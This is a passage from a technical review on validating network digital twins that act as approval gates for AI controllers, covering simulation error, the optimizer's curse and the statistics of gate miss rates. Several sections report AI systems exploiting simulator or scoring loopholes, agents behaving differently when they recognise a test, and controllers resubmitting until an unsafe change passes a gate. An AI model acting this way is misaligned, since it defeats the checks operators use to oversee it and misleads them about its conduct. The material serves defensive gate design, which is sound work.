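The two results are compatible because Pantheon's emulators imitate paths that researchers had measured, whereas Puffer's viewers arrived over thousands of paths that nobody had modelled. An operator with a good twin is closer to Pantheon's situation for its own links and to Puffer's for its users.

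Recent radio studies have cleaner designs but less realistic final tests. In *MORPH*, Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues (2026) trained three controllers to divide a cell's capacity between services. The controllers differed only in the source of the throughput figures they learned from: a fast radio simulator, measurements from complete 5G software, or both. The controller that used both met the services' targets most reliably.

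The final test also ran on the 5G software, with an imitated radio channel. Only one phone was active at a time, because running several at once overloaded the computer and distorted the measurements. The comparison is good evidence for combining the two sources, but it doesn't measure what happens when real phones compete for capacity. None of these studies moves a learned controller from a twin to a live wide-area network and measures how much performance it loses.

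#### Narrowing the gap

A common way to narrow the gap is domain randomisation, which trains a controller in many versions of the simulator. Instead of assuming that a base station can hold 1,000 waiting packets, for example, the simulator might pick a new value between 100 and 1,000 for each run. Training then looks for the controller π with the best average performance:

maximise E[J(π, ξ)]

where ξ is one set of simulator settings, J is the controller's performance with those settings, and E is the average over all of them. This makes the controller less dependent on any single wrong value. It gives no protection if the real value lies outside the range, or if the simulator leaves out the part of the network that causes trouble. Domain adaptation takes the opposite approach and uses real data to make the simulated data more realistic.

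The most systematic comparison of such methods comes from road traffic. *Sim2Signal* (Lavoe, Yao and Mohanty, 2026) tested 18 of them on traffic-light controllers. It separately introduced errors in what the controller observes, what its commands do, how traffic responds, and what counts as success. All four kinds of error have equivalents in communication networks, such as missing measurements or ignored commands.

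Across 33 settings and ten road networks, no method was reliable for every kind of error. A method that helped in one case could fail in another, except when the error was in the effects of commands. The most effective methods generally estimated what had changed instead of trying to make the controller insensitive to change. If this also holds for communication networks, it favours designs like OpenTwin, which keeps measuring its own error, over training on a growing number of random variations.

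Tests with deliberately introduced errors provide limited evidence, because they include only mismatches that the researchers thought of. For example, Almohammedi and colleagues designed a system to stop following an inaccurate twin. They used the same simulator for the "live" network and the twin, and changed only the transmit power that the twin assumed for neighbouring cells. This is a clean test of whether the system notices a known error, but it can't show how the system would cope with other mismatches, such as an unfamiliar scheduler.

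### Which mismatches better data can reduce

Better data helps when the copy already represents something but has the wrong value for it, such as the material of a wall or a constant error in signal strength. It can also help fill in a missing rule, such as the formula for choosing links. A fresh snapshot can correct most out-of-date settings, and the manufacturer's own software can reproduce some vendor-specific behaviour.

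Data can't make up for a component that a twin or emulator lacks. Chip faults and the behaviour of real radio receivers first show up in tests on physical equipment, in a laboratory or on the live network. Timing only partly depends on such tests, because an operator can calculate which orders of updates are dangerous but has to measure how long each update takes on real routers.

| Mismatch | Environments affected | Live evidence that would reveal it | What would reduce it |
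|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven splitting of traffic | Formal models, most emulators | Load on each parallel link | Data: the chip's formula and real packet headers |
| Traffic that reacts to capacity | Replayed traffic, simulators with a generic scheduler | Demand before and after similar changes | Data: measurements of the live scheduler and users |
| Queueing delay and jitter | Formal models, traffic totals, slow virtual routers | Packet delay and queue lengths | Data in part; full-speed tests on real devices |
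| Flapping links, lost optical capacity | All software copies | Link fault logs, packet-loss counters | Data, once the fault has appeared |
| Chip faults | All software copies | Test packets that vanish although the route is correct | Physical tests only |
| Faulty management software | Any test that bypasses it | Differences between the approved and installed settings | Running the same software on the copy |
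| Loops and losses during a change | Before-and-after comparisons, emulators with different timing | Expired hop limits, brief bursts of loss | Calculating a safe order; physical tests for timing |
| Wrong materials or positions | Ray tracing, channel emulators | Signal quality at known places | Data: measurements on site |
| Differences between real and software phones | Radio simulators and emulators | Throughput of real phones at a known signal quality | Physical tests to find them, then calibration |

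## How the controller can make a good twin misleading

More measurements can reduce a twin's errors but not remove them, and the harm from the remaining errors depends on how the controller uses the twin. If the controller proposes a single action, the twin's error for that action will usually be typical in size, but a controller that searches thousands of actions for the best prediction is likely to find the twin's worst errors, even if the twin is accurate on average.

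### Picking the best score

Suppose a controller compares 100 ways of rerouting traffic and keeps the one with the lowest predicted load on the busiest link. If all 100 would produce the same load on the live network, their predictions differ only because of the twin's errors. The controller then picks the routing that those errors make look best.

The size of this effect is easy to work out if the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. The chance that one error is below x × s is Φ(x), the standard normal distribution function, so the chance that all 100 are below it is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰. The largest error is as likely to be above as below the point where this equals one half:

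Φ(x) = 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.9931, so x ≈ 2.46

The average is slightly higher, at about 2.5s, because the largest error is occasionally very large.

An admission gate compares the prediction with a limit, so this can lead to false approvals. Suppose the limit is a load of 80%, every routing would really produce 83%, and s is 2 percentage points. The gate wrongly passes any one routing with a probability of 6.7%, but a controller can keep trying:

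| Routings tried | Average of the lowest prediction | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 79.9% | 50% |
| 100 | 78.0% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 76.5% | Almost 100% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) derives it from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the lowest prediction is, on average, no higher than the lowest of the average predictions. The bias therefore doesn't depend on the errors being normally distributed.

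If the actions really differ, part of the winner's high score reflects a real advantage. When the true differences are spread as widely as the errors, half of the winner's lead is real, and the twin overrates the winner by about 1.8s. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which is about randomised experiments, separates choosing a winner from estimating its value. Choosing the option with the highest score can be sound even though that score is too high. A controller that only ranks actions may therefore do well with a twin whose predictions are too inaccurate for a gate to rely on.

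Errors that affect all candidates equally don't change which one wins. If three quarters of the error variance is common to all 100 routings, the selection effect halves to about 1.25s. Rerunning the winning action with new random numbers removes the part of its lead that came from chance in the simulation, but not an error caused by a wrong setting, because the new run uses the same setting.

### Why ordinary test cases are not enough

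The calculation assumed that the twin is equally reliable for every action. Real twins are usually better at predicting the effects of common actions, because most of their data comes from those actions.

Suppose a twin scores 99% of possible actions exactly and overrates the other 1% by 30 points. Its average error is only 0.3 points, and a check of 50 randomly chosen actions has a 61% chance of missing every overrated one. But a controller that uses the twin to score 1,000 randomly chosen actions will almost certainly include some overrated ones, and the extra 30 points will probably put one of them first.

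*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case. Its model is accurate, stable and well calibrated, and comes from data in which treatments were assigned at random. The model predicts a large benefit from the treatment it rates best, but the real benefit is zero. Choosing the treatment with one part of the data and evaluating it with another doesn't solve the problem, because both parts are sparse in the same region. The example is artificial, but the paper argues that simple methods such as linear regression can behave similarly when there are many variables.

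A twin's accuracy on past changes is weak evidence that it will be accurate on changes that an optimiser found. An operator's engineers rarely set a cell's power, antenna tilt and handover rules to unusual values all at once, but an optimiser may do so routinely.

### Controllers that exploit simulator errors

A controller that learns inside a simulator can even build its whole strategy around a fault in it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects accounts of this from AI researchers. In one experiment, programs learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The seekers learned to ride on top of a box, because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that forced it through the wall, so the seekers couldn't use it.

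An experiment with the video game Doom is a closer parallel to a learned network twin. Researchers trained one neural network to imitate the game and a second to play inside the imitation. The player found ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed. None of this worked in the real game. The player had access to the imitation's internal state, which made the imitation's faults easier to find. An operator can at least remove that advantage by showing a controller only measurements that the live network would also provide.

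Testing on physical equipment doesn't rule out exploitation either. In a 2002 experiment, a search program had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal, on real hardware. It instead built a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The test sampled the output for only two milliseconds at a time, and over that time the signals looked steady enough. A network test that measures delay for only a few seconds after a change has a similar weakness.

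Language models can also find loopholes in the scoring program. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses them to rewrite code repeatedly to improve its score. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians using it often got results that exploited such loopholes. In one case, the system defined a new kind of list and changed what its length meant. Another AI agent reviewed each experiment's design for loopholes beforehand, but users still had to watch early runs, fix the scoring and start again. An agent that proposes network changes should therefore not have permission to edit the twin or its tests.

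None of these cases involves a communication network. *Mowgli* (2024), a paper on controlling video-call quality, cites earlier studies in which controllers trained in simulation performed poorly for real users. The cause might be exploitation or just the ordinary sim-to-real gap. Operators could check for exploitation by running both the learned controller and a simple fixed rule in the simulator and on the live network. If the simulator is unrealistic for both, both should perform worse on the live network. A much larger drop for the learned controller would suggest that it had fitted itself to the simulator's errors.

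### Making the twin account for its own uncertainty

In *A Bayesian Framework for Digital Twin-Based Control, Monitoring, and Data Collection*, Ruah, Simeone and Al-Hashimi (2022) studied this problem, which they call "model exploitation", in a small radio network. Four sensors share a channel to a base station. A packet sent alone always arrives. When two sensors send at once, one packet arrives 80% of the time and both arrive the other 20%. When three or more send at once, all packets are lost. The twin has to learn these probabilities from a few time slots in which the sensors send at random.

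An ordinary twin keeps only the best-fitting set of odds. Suppose the data include no slot in which exactly three sensors sent at once. With the settings in this experiment, the ordinary twin would assign equal odds to zero, one, two and three arrivals, which gives an average of 1.5 packets. Two sensors really deliver 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 packets on average. A controller trained on this twin would have a reason to make three sensors send together, although doing so really delivers nothing.

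A Bayesian twin instead keeps a probability distribution over the possible odds. The controller trains on many models drawn from this distribution. These models differ most where data is scarce, so the controller is less likely to rely on one model's mistake. With ten slots of data, the Bayesian twin's controllers delivered 20% more packets than the ordinary twin's. With more data the advantage disappeared, and both did about as well as a controller trained directly on the network.

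Another test compared forecasts of lost packets. The two twins were about equally accurate, but the ordinary twin often assigned high confidence to wrong forecasts, especially when predicting further ahead. A gate needs a warning when a forecast is doubtful, and comparing average accuracy would not have revealed this difference. To get the extra information, Ruah and colleagues used 20 times as many simulation runs, with 100 for each of 20 models instead of 100 for one.

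A serious limitation of this evidence is that the "real" network in these tests was also a simulator. Both twins had the correct rules for how the sensors' buffers fill and which sensors' data are related, so only the probabilities were uncertain. Models of a real network may all lack a mechanism, such as the way a manufacturer's scheduler favours busy users, in which case they would agree with one another but all be wrong.

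#### Adding caution to the gate

A gate that averages the predictions of many models can still approve an action that some of them predict is unsafe. Suppose 18 of 20 models predict a load of 67% and the other two predict 95%. The average is just under 70%, so a gate with an 80% limit would approve the action. A stricter gate could subtract a penalty from an action's score that grows with the models' disagreement, or require 19 of the 20 models to predict a safe load. Either rule would also discourage a controller from searching where the twin has little data.

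The safety margin should also grow with the number of actions tried. In the rerouting example, s is 2 points. A gate that checks one action needs a margin of 1.64s, or 3.3 points, to keep the chance of approving an action with a true load just above 80% to 5%. If it checks 100 actions and the chance for the whole set must stay at 5%, it can allow only 0.05% for each. The margin is then 3.3s, or 6.6 points, so the gate would refuse any routing with a predicted load above 73.4%. The larger margin causes more false refusals. The calculation assumes normally distributed errors of the same size everywhere, which is least likely to be true of the unusual actions that an optimiser finds.

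OpenTwin's gate widens its range after bad predictions, so it would partly adjust to a controller that searches hard. But it would adjust only after some bad predictions, and its range would become too narrow again if the controller began to search harder.

#### A second twin

An operator can also keep a second twin that the controller never uses for its search. If the two twins' errors are independent, the second twin's errors will favor the winning action no more than any other. In the rerouting example, the second twin would predict 83% on average and reject the winner about 93% of the time.

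Independence is hard to achieve because two twins built from the same data with the same software will tend to make the same mistakes, as happened with the two halves of the data in the artificial example. A packet simulator is a better check on a learned model than another learned model, provided the model being checked wasn't trained on that simulator's output.

The held-out twin also loses its value if the controller can keep resubmitting. The controller learns something from each refusal, and even without learning, it is more likely to get an unsafe routing approved the more often it tries. If it submitted the winners of ten separate searches, there would be a 50% chance that at least one unsafe routing would pass the held-out twin. The gate should therefore count all attempts made for the same purpose, including reworded requests.

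### Safe actions that conflict

Two controllers' actions can each pass in an exact twin and still do harm together, just like two configuration changes tested on the same snapshot. Suppose a cell is at 50% of capacity, with a limit of 80%, and two energy-saving xApps each request that a different neighboring small cell be put to sleep. Each request would add 20 percentage points to the first cell's load, so the twin correctly predicts 70% for each. If the gate approves both, the load reaches 90%.

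The gate can prevent this by adding every approved action to the twin before it tests the next one, so the second request would fail. Checking every pair of requests separately isn't enough. If putting each of three small cells to sleep would add 12 points to the load, any two could sleep safely, at 74%, but all three would bring the load to 86%. Checking pairs also becomes slow, since 20 controllers form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs.

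Testing requests in order doesn't stop controllers from undoing each other's work. An energy controller might switch off a cell because demand is low, and a capacity controller might switch it back on because it expects more traffic. Each action passes its test, but users may lose service briefly every time the cell switches off. A minimum time between opposite commands would make these interruptions less frequent.

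According to Belter and Głąbowski, existing methods for handling conflicts between xApps are mostly fixed rules that block some actions or restore the old settings after performance has already fallen.

### Approvals that lapse

In their September 2026 review, Belter and Głąbowski argue that predicting what an action will do is different from deciding whether to permit it. A twin can predict the outcome under the conditions it was given, but the decision to permit the action also depends on whether those conditions still hold, what other controllers are doing and which purpose matters most to the operator.

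In their example, three controllers work in one radio network: one saves energy, one provides capacity and one protects service quality. Traffic is low, so the energy controller sends a request to switch off a carrier, a block of radio spectrum that a cell uses. The request depends on three assumptions: demand will stay below a threshold, the remaining capacity will be enough, and no other controller needs the carrier. All three are true, so the request passes.

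Before the command runs, the capacity controller forecasts a rise in traffic and requests more resources. The approval is no longer valid, even though the energy controller made no error and the original prediction was correct for its conditions. The operator ranks service above energy saving, so the system lowers the carrier's power instead of switching it off. It could also delay or reject the command, or switch the carrier back on if it were already off.

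To make this possible, each decision d would carry more than the action a:

d = (a, α, δ)

Here α is the set of assumptions and δ lists what the decision depends on, such as shared equipment or another controller's plans. The decision is valid at time t only if the network's state at that time satisfies α and nothing in δ has changed by more than an acceptable amount. Aether already does something similar for configurations by retesting a change when the relevant part of its snapshot differs. The proposal extends the idea to the purposes of other controllers and keeps checking after the action has run.

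A neural network doesn't come with a list of its assumptions. Belter and Głąbowski suggest building the list from the operator's rules, the state of the controlled network at the time of the decision, and a record of the conditions in which similar decisions went well or badly. Methods that estimate which inputs influenced the decision could add to it. When the list is incomplete, the approval would be valid only while the relevant conditions stay the same.

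This default is safe, but in a network that changes as often as Tencent's, many approvals would lapse unless the system could tell which changes matter. The default also works only for conditions that the system monitors. If nobody has recorded that a carrier serves a hospital's alarm system, no change at the hospital will cancel the approval.

Time is the other constraint, because the controller's decision, the check and the command must all fit inside the control loop. If the loop takes 100 milliseconds, and the decision uses 60 and the command 30, the check has 10. Belter and Głąbowski therefore propose a short check before each action and a slower analysis in the background. Their paper is a review with a proposed design. They have not built the system, so there are no measurements of how many conflicts it would catch or how many safe actions it would block.

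### Agents that recognise a test

Language-model agents can also notice that they are being tested and behave differently. This matters mainly when an operator watches an agent work in an emulated network and then lets it act on the live network without checking each step. If a gate instead tests a finished configuration change, the same commands will have the same effect whatever the agent believed when it wrote them.

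OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models' behavior in a test of whether they respect warnings with their behavior in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of the test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real cases. All six behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

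The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for a trick. The test cases and real cases matched only roughly, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

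Recognising a test can also make an agent look better than it is. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, researchers edited the models' written reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the models lied or secretly broke rules more often when the researchers removed the thought that they were being tested, and less often when they added it. An operator therefore can't correct for the effect as if it always went in one direction.

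None of these measurements involved an agent running a network, so they don't provide a rate for such an agent. But an emulated network contains many possible clues that it isn't real. Virtual routers may report a virtual model name, traffic may be absent or oddly regular, and the copied configurations may lack their encryption commands. Infobae reports that newer models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and artificial data, even in simulations based on real conversations. A newer agent may therefore detect a twin that its predecessor did not.

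The IETF requires simulated and real state to be kept clearly separate, but an agent that can see a label marking the simulation knows it is in a test. The operator could keep the label in the surrounding management system, where the agent can't read it. An agent might also mistake the live network for a laboratory copy and try a risky command to see what happens, so the live network needs its own limits on what the agent can do.

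Reading an agent's reasoning helps to show whether it suspects a test, but reasoning that mentions no suspicion is only weak evidence that the agent has none. Anthropic considers it possible that its models recognise tests more consistently than researchers can detect, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

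An operator can get better evidence by comparing how the agent behaves in the twin and on the live network, as Hsu and Arnesen did. For example, the agent could first diagnose faults on the live network with read-only access. The operator could then recreate the same faults in the twin and compare the commands the agent proposed in each. A large difference would show that the agent's behaviour in the twin is a poor guide to its behaviour on the live network. Close agreement would be reassuring about diagnosis, but not about what the agent would do with permission to make changes.

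## What a twin must show before its verdict counts

Comparing an agent's behaviour in the twin and on the live network tests the agent, so the twin needs its own test before an operator lets a gate approve changes based on the twin's predictions. *The Digital Twin Landscape*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, calls this validation and defines it as finding out how accurately a model represents the real world for its intended uses. By that definition, a twin is valid only for a particular use.

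### Stating the use

Validation starts with a written statement of which actions the gate may approve and which harms it must prevent. "Testing configuration changes" is too broad to check. A usable statement might cover access-rule edits on branch-office routers of two named models and software versions, while all links are up. Harm might mean that a permitted service becomes unreachable, a forbidden one becomes reachable, or engineers can no longer log in. Any action the statement doesn't cover goes to a person.

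The twin's stated use determines which data it needs. *Network Digital Twin for enhanced zero-touch network and service management* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, recommends that a twin's inputs, outputs and underlying data be specific to its use.

It also determines how to measure error. The National Academies mention average error, worst-case error and risk-based measures as options. For a gate with a load limit of 80%, the operator needs to know how often the true load exceeds 80% when the twin predicts less.

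### Comparing predictions with outcomes

The next step is to compare the twin's predictions with what happens on the live network. The twin must store each prediction before the change runs, because engineers who know the outcome can adjust the model until it matches. The comparison can use changes that people have approved in the usual way, so the twin doesn't need any authority at this stage.

The comparison also needs a baseline. Suppose 95 of 100 changes leave every link's load within two percentage points of its earlier value. A program that always predicted "no change" would be right 95% of the time. A twin with the same score might have been wrong about all five changes that mattered.

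EANTC's *Digital Twin* describes a comparison of this kind from 2026. EANTC, an independent test laboratory in Berlin, used a physical network with equipment from several manufacturers. A Cisco controller imported the network's topology and built the twin. Engineers used the twin to predict what would happen if they added nodes and links, if a link failed, and if they changed a link's routing cost. They repeated each change on the physical equipment, and the routing matched the prediction each time.

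Making the predictions first was right, and using several makers' routers made the test harder than using one maker's would have. But three matches are weak evidence, because a twin with a 63% chance of being wrong on each prediction would still get all three right about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The trials also compared only routing behaviour, and none of the three changes was a mistake that the twin should have caught. They therefore support using such a twin to plan routes, but they don't show how often a twin used as a gate would miss mistakes, or how well it predicts load or delay.

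To find out how many of the refused changes were safe, an operator has to run a sample of them on laboratory equipment, or on the live network if the possible harm is small.

### Replaying incidents and planting faults

Few of the changes that people have already reviewed are faulty, so the operator has to find faulty ones elsewhere. Past incidents are the most realistic source. Engineers load the network's state from just before an incident and submit the change that caused it, which the gate should refuse. They should also submit the corrected change they made afterwards, which the gate should approve. Without this second test, a gate that refused everything would pass. ETSI's specification requires systems to support this kind of "what-if" analysis of past events.

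An incident is weak evidence for a twin if the twin's developers have already studied it, as Aether's developers had. The operator can avoid this problem by setting some incidents aside before anyone builds the twin.

Engineers can get more test cases by planting faults. They take a change that worked and break it in a known way, for instance by widening a netmask, deleting a backup route or reversing two commands. They then count how many of the broken changes the gate approves for each type of fault.

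Some of the altered changes may be harmless, such as one that only deletes a duplicate rule, so someone has to identify the harmful ones without relying on the twin. If the twin's own verdicts were used, every fault it missed would count as harmless, and its miss rate would always be zero. The best check is a trial on physical devices, and the next best is review by an engineer who hasn't seen the twin's results.

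The operator should also plant faults in the twin's data, for example by removing a router from the snapshot, using a day-old snapshot, or doubling a link's recorded capacity. The gate should detect the bad data and withhold approval from any action that relies on it.

### What an approval is worth

These tests measure the share of faulty changes that the gate blocks and the share of sound changes that it blocks. The probability that an approved change is sound depends on both rates and on how many of the proposed changes are faulty.

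Suppose a gate performs as Aether did in its eight synthetic scenarios. It blocks 94% of faulty changes and, as its precision implies, about 53% of sound ones. An AI controller proposes 1,000 changes, of which 50 are faulty:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Blocked | 47 | 502 | 549 |
| Approved | 3 | 448 | 451 |

Before the test, 5% of the changes were faulty. Of the 451 approved changes, 3 were (about 0.7%), so this gate's approval is useful evidence that a change is not faulty.

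A refusal is much weaker evidence. Only 47 of the 549 blocked changes are faulty, or 8.6%, compared with 64% in Aether's own tests. The gate is no worse at telling faulty changes from sound ones, but only one in 20 changes here is faulty, compared with half in those tests, so there are far more sound changes for it to block by mistake.

The general formula is

risk after approval = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

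where p is the share of proposed changes that are faulty, d is the share of faulty changes that the gate blocks, and f is the share of sound changes that it blocks. If a gate blocked changes at random, d and f would be equal and the formula would reduce to p. Blocking many changes therefore doesn't make the approved ones any safer unless the gate blocks faulty changes more often than sound ones.

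The 502 false refusals can also undo the gate's benefit. An engineer who finds that more than nine in ten of the 549 refusals were mistakes may start approving them without reading closely. If the engineer approved them all, the 47 faulty changes that the gate caught would go ahead.

#### When one type of fault is harder to catch

In its backup-path scenario, Aether caught only 60% of the faulty changes and wrongly refused about 30% of the sound ones. If all 50 faulty changes were of this type, 20 would get through among about 685 approvals, for a risk of 2.9%. If the gate instead blocked sound changes at the overall rate of 53%, approvals would fall to about 467 and the risk would rise to 4.3%, hardly better than the 5% without a gate.

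The overall detection rate of 94% gives each of the eight scenarios equal weight, but faults on a live network won't occur in equal proportions. If half of the 50 faulty changes affected backup paths and the rest were spread evenly across the other seven types, about ten would get through instead of three. An operator should calculate the risk from its own mix of changes and keep a person in charge of any type that the gate often misses.

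### How many faults the test needs

Even a gate that catches every fault in a test may miss some later. If its true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches n independent faults in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m ≈ 3/n

If a gate catches all n faults in a test, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Catching all of 30 faults therefore supports a miss rate below about 10%. Supporting a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 faults without a miss.

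One miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 faults, and two misses raise it to about 6,300. The gate also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. If it missed one fault in 1,000, it would miss three of the 3,000 on average and would catch all of them only 5% of the time.

No operator has a record of 3,000 comparable incidents. ByteDance had roughly 33 change-related incidents in three years, and at that rate it would need more than 270 years to reach 3,000. Engineers can plant faults to supply the rest, but the resulting limit applies only to the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

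#### Why repeated runs count for less

The rule of three assumes that the faults are independent and typical of those the gate will face. Repeating a few scenarios many times doesn't meet this condition. Auge and colleagues ran each of four wordings of a request ten times, so their eight faulty changes could produce 320 results.

These repetitions help measure how consistent the language models are, but they reveal little about how Aether would handle a ninth fault. If its tools can't represent the router feature that causes a fault, Aether will probably miss that fault in all 40 runs.

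A standard correction for repeated measurements gives the number of independent cases they are worth:

effective number = n / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here n is the total number of runs, k is the number of runs per fault, and r is the correlation between runs on the same fault. With 320 runs, 40 per fault and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the effective number of runs is about 16. If runs on the same fault always gave the same result, the effective number would be eight.

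Aether also caught both past incidents in every run. Repeated runs of the same incident count only once when estimating how often Aether would miss a new kind of fault, so there are only two successes, which are compatible with a miss rate as high as 78%.

### More evidence for more harmful actions

An operator can work out how much evidence it needs from the amount of harm it is willing to accept. Let F be the number of faulty changes that the controller proposes in a year, H the harm from approving one of them, and L the total harm that the operator will accept in a year. The miss rate then has to satisfy

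m ≤ L / (F × H)

By the rule of three, the gate must catch at least 3FH/L independent faults without a miss. The number of test cases therefore rises in proportion to the harm. The following invented example assumes 50 faulty proposals a year and an acceptable loss of 1,000 user-hours, where one user-hour means one person without service for an hour:

| Result of one false approval | User-hours lost | Highest acceptable miss rate | Faults to catch without a miss |
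|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people offline for two hours | 200 | 10% | 30 |
| 10,000 people offline for two hours | 20,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 1 million people offline for two hours | 2,000,000 | 0.001% | 300,000 |

A thorough test programme could cover the first row in a few days. It could not feasibly cover the last row, so for such a change the operator has to either reduce the possible harm, for example by releasing the change in stages, or rely on more than the twin.

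A second check can greatly reduce the number of test cases needed. If two checks each miss at most 3% of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss at most 0.09%. Each check would then need about 100 test cases instead of 3,000. But two tools that use the same faulty snapshot will tend to miss the same faults, so the operator should also test them together on planted faults.

The same shortage of cases limits gates that learn from their own errors, such as OpenTwin's.

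### Sites and devices the twin has not seen

Developers adjust a twin to match measurements from particular sites, so it may be less accurate elsewhere. To check, they can build the twin with data from nine of ten sites, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each site has been left out once. The same method works for router models, base stations and phones.

Test position matters even within one site. In the trial by Saeizadeh and colleagues, the twin was far less accurate for the hidden phone than for the one in clear view. A validation that used only the phone in view would have been very misleading, however many measurements it included.

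A familiar site can also enter a state for which the twin was not validated. The National Academies warn that, over its lifetime, a physical system may reach states far from those the twin's developers considered when they first verified it. A network might, for example, carry record evening traffic while a major link is down. If the gate will have to approve changes under such conditions, the validation should include them. If the validation does not include them, the gate should stop approving changes when they occur.

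### Age, blind spots and expiry

Each prediction should come with a record of how far to trust it. The National Academies consider a confidence level a necessary part of a twin's output. *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, lists accurate timestamps for both the physical object and the twin among its 14 considerations for trusting a twin. For a network, the record should also list any devices that failed to respond during data collection and any features the twin leaves out.

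The gate has to use this record, because a warning in a log won't stop a command. A gate built on Crescent, for example, should not approve a change to the link encryption commands that Crescent deletes, even if every test passes.

A validation also applies only to the system that the engineers tested. According to the National Academies, engineers must keep repeating it as the physical system, the models, the data and the decisions change. After a router software upgrade, for example, a network operator might suspend automatic approvals for that router model until the gate passes the planted-fault tests again.

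A new controller should have the same effect, even if the twin and the network have not changed. If it searches harder than its predecessor, a miss rate measured on the predecessor's proposals may be too low for the new one.

### Checking by someone else

The people who build a twin are badly placed to validate it, because they know which cases it handles well and can keep adjusting it until it passes. Someone else, perhaps another team in the same company, should choose the incidents and planted faults, keep them secret from the builders, and set the pass mark before seeing any results.

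The checker should also limit the number of attempts. A gate that misses 1% of faults has about a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If its builders could submit it ten times unchanged, with 300 new faults each time, the chance of at least one perfect result would be about 40%.

As another independent check, NIST proposes using more than one independently built twin of the same object. The idea comes from highly critical software, where engineers sometimes run several versions in parallel and a voting program chooses the final output. A network operator could require a change to test as safe in every twin before approving it, but a false alarm from any one twin would then block a sound change.

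NIST also says it is unclear which test methods best show that a twin is correct. One option it mentions is to treat the twin as untestable and use it as the standard of correctness. That would be a bad choice for an admission gate, because if the twin approved a change that then cut off users, the approval would still count as correct.

### What official guidance requires

Official documents agree that a twin should suit its purpose, but they provide few numbers that an operator could use as a pass mark.

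| Guidance | Status | Most relevant provision |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies | Advisory report, 2024 | Repeat validation as the system, models, data or task change |
| ASME, models for medical devices | Voluntary standard, 2018 edition | Match the evidence to the reliance on the model and the cost of a wrong decision |
| NIST | Final report, February 2025 | Assess whether twin and object give the same outputs for the same inputs |
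| ITU-T, machine-learning sandboxes | Recommendation, September 2022 | Check that the simulated network works correctly |
| ETSI, automated networks | Group specification, December 2024 | Make the twin specific to its use |
| 3GPP, mobile-network twins | Technical specification, April 2026 version | Approximate the real network's results well |
| EU AI Act | Law, adopted in 2024 | Test high-risk AI systems against thresholds set in advance |

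#### Engineering standards

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has the most developed approach. Its standard for computer models of medical devices, VVUQ 40, ties the required evidence to how much a decision relies on the model and what happens if the decision is wrong. ASME (2026) lists it alongside VVUQ 50.1, a guide that covers a model's life from setting its requirements to retiring it.

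An operator could apply this principle by requiring less evidence for a twin that only ranks options for an engineer than for one that approves the same changes alone, because in the second case the decision relies entirely on the twin. The scope of ASME's *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018) includes the responsible subcommittee's opinion that the framework is general enough for other disciplines. The standard is not a step-by-step guide and provides no quantitative method, so the operator would have to set its own miss rate and number of test cases.

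ISO may publish a standard for validating digital twins in manufacturing. Its *Automation systems and integration* (2026) proposes principles, requirements and procedures, but the proposal was still at an early stage in June 2026 and would not cover communication networks.

#### Network standards

The network standards focus more on connecting a twin to other systems than on proving it accurate. *Architectural framework for Machine Learning Sandbox in future networks including IMT-2020* (2022), from the ITU's standards arm, ITU-T, covers isolated environments for training and testing learned models before they reach a live network. The draft sent for approval in July 2022 has 26 requirements, 20 of them mandatory and six recommended.

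The draft requires a sandbox to provide sanity checks on the simulated network. The sandbox must also support testing several learning systems at the same time, including their combined effect on the network, which could reveal conflicts between controllers. But the draft only recommends that the simulated data be of good quality and similar to the live network, and it sets no minimum accuracy. A sandbox could therefore comply with the draft while being a poor copy of the operator's network.

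ETSI's specification for automated networks has a similar gap. Its requirements include a way to validate the synthetic data a twin can use when real measurements are missing, but no equivalent for the twin's own predictions about the network. Its use-case description suggests a method that would work for both, which is to collect real data when the predicted time arrives and compare it with the synthetic data or the prediction.

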